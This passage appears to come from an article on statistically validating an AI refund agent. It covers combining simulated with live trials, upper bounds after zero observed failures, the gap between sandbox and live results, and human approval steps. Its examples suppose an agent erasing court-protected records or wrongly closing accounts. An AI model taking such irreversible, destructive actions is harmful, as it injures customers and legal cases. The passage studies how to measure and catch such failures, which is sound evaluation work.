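where k is the number of extra simulated trials and ρ the correlation between simulated and real results. They measured how close a self-driving car came to other vehicles at intersections. With a correlation of 0.995, 138 pairs and 781 extra simulations were as informative as 807 real measurements. The simulator rebuilt scenes from recorded drives, which probably explains much of the close match. For a walking robot's speed errors, the correlation was only 0.07, and the simulations reduced the variance by 0.3%.

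Badithela and colleagues caution that intervals from this weighted method can be too narrow when there are few pairs, because it estimates both the weight and the variance from those pairs. *X4Val* (2026) extends the approach to data without matching pairs, such as results from another location. That could help the retailer use tests of earlier versions of its agent, but the retailer would still need live results for the current version.

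### When no live run fails

Suppose the agent completes n live tasks without a failure. If its true failure rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance of this is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

```
(1 − p)^n = 0.05
p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n
```

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 20, which is about 2.996. After 300 clean runs, the failure rate could still be 1%, or 200 of the retailer's 20,000 accounts. Waghmare and Sufi's guard missed none of 29 attacks, but it could still miss about 10% of attacks, even if those runs were independent and typical.

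Live runs are often not independent. If the provider runs its fraud check only at the end of the month, 300 refunds issued on the 10th provide no evidence about how the agent handles it.

Ten thousand clean sandbox runs give an upper bound of 0.03%, but only for failures in the sandbox. If δ is the share of tasks that succeed in the sandbox and fail live, then

```
live failure rate ≤ sandbox failure rate + δ
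```

This isn't useful for judging the live system without a limit on δ. The retailer could estimate δ from 200 paired tasks, but if the sandbox and live results agree on all of them, the bound on δ is again 3/200, or 1.5%. Adding the sandbox's 0.03% gives 1.53%, slightly worse than the 1.5% from the same live runs alone.

The retailer can sometimes also limit δ by checking a rule directly. If the payment provider rejects every refund larger than the original payment, the retailer can confirm that rule and does not need 3,000 live refunds to rule out larger ones. It has no such rule to check for a court order that exists only in a lawyer's inbox.

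### Why live trials are scarcest for irreversible actions

To show that a failure rate is below p, the retailer needs about 3/p live runs without a failure. An agent whose failure rate is exactly p would fail three times on average in that many runs, however small p is. Three failures would cost about $105 if each were a duplicate $35 payment, but would destroy evidence in three legal cases if each erased records that a court has protected.

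The retailer also cannot reset the account's history for a second trial. Disposable accounts don't solve this, since an account is disposable only if nobody needs its history.

A careful retailer will therefore leave the riskiest accounts out of its live sample, so the corrected estimate applies only to the others. Suppose it excludes the 5% of accounts with legal or inheritance problems and finds a 4.5% failure rate on the rest. If the agent would fail on 30% of the excluded accounts, the overall rate is about 5.8%, and the additional failures are probably the most serious. Luo and colleagues acknowledge a related limit of their method, which estimates average performance and not the risk of extreme outcomes.

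Roboticists have the same difficulty. Sun and colleagues describe collecting failed stops on a real humanoid robot as unsafe and impractical. They instead record the robot's states during normal operation, load them into a simulator and trigger the stop there. The retailer could similarly copy a live account into the sandbox just before the agent would close it. The starting state would then be accurate, at least for the systems the retailer can copy, but what happens after the closure would still be simulated.

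An approval step can provide some live data without the harm. If a reviewer blocks attempts to erase protected records, the retailer can still count them, though the count will miss any that the reviewer didn't recognise as harmful.
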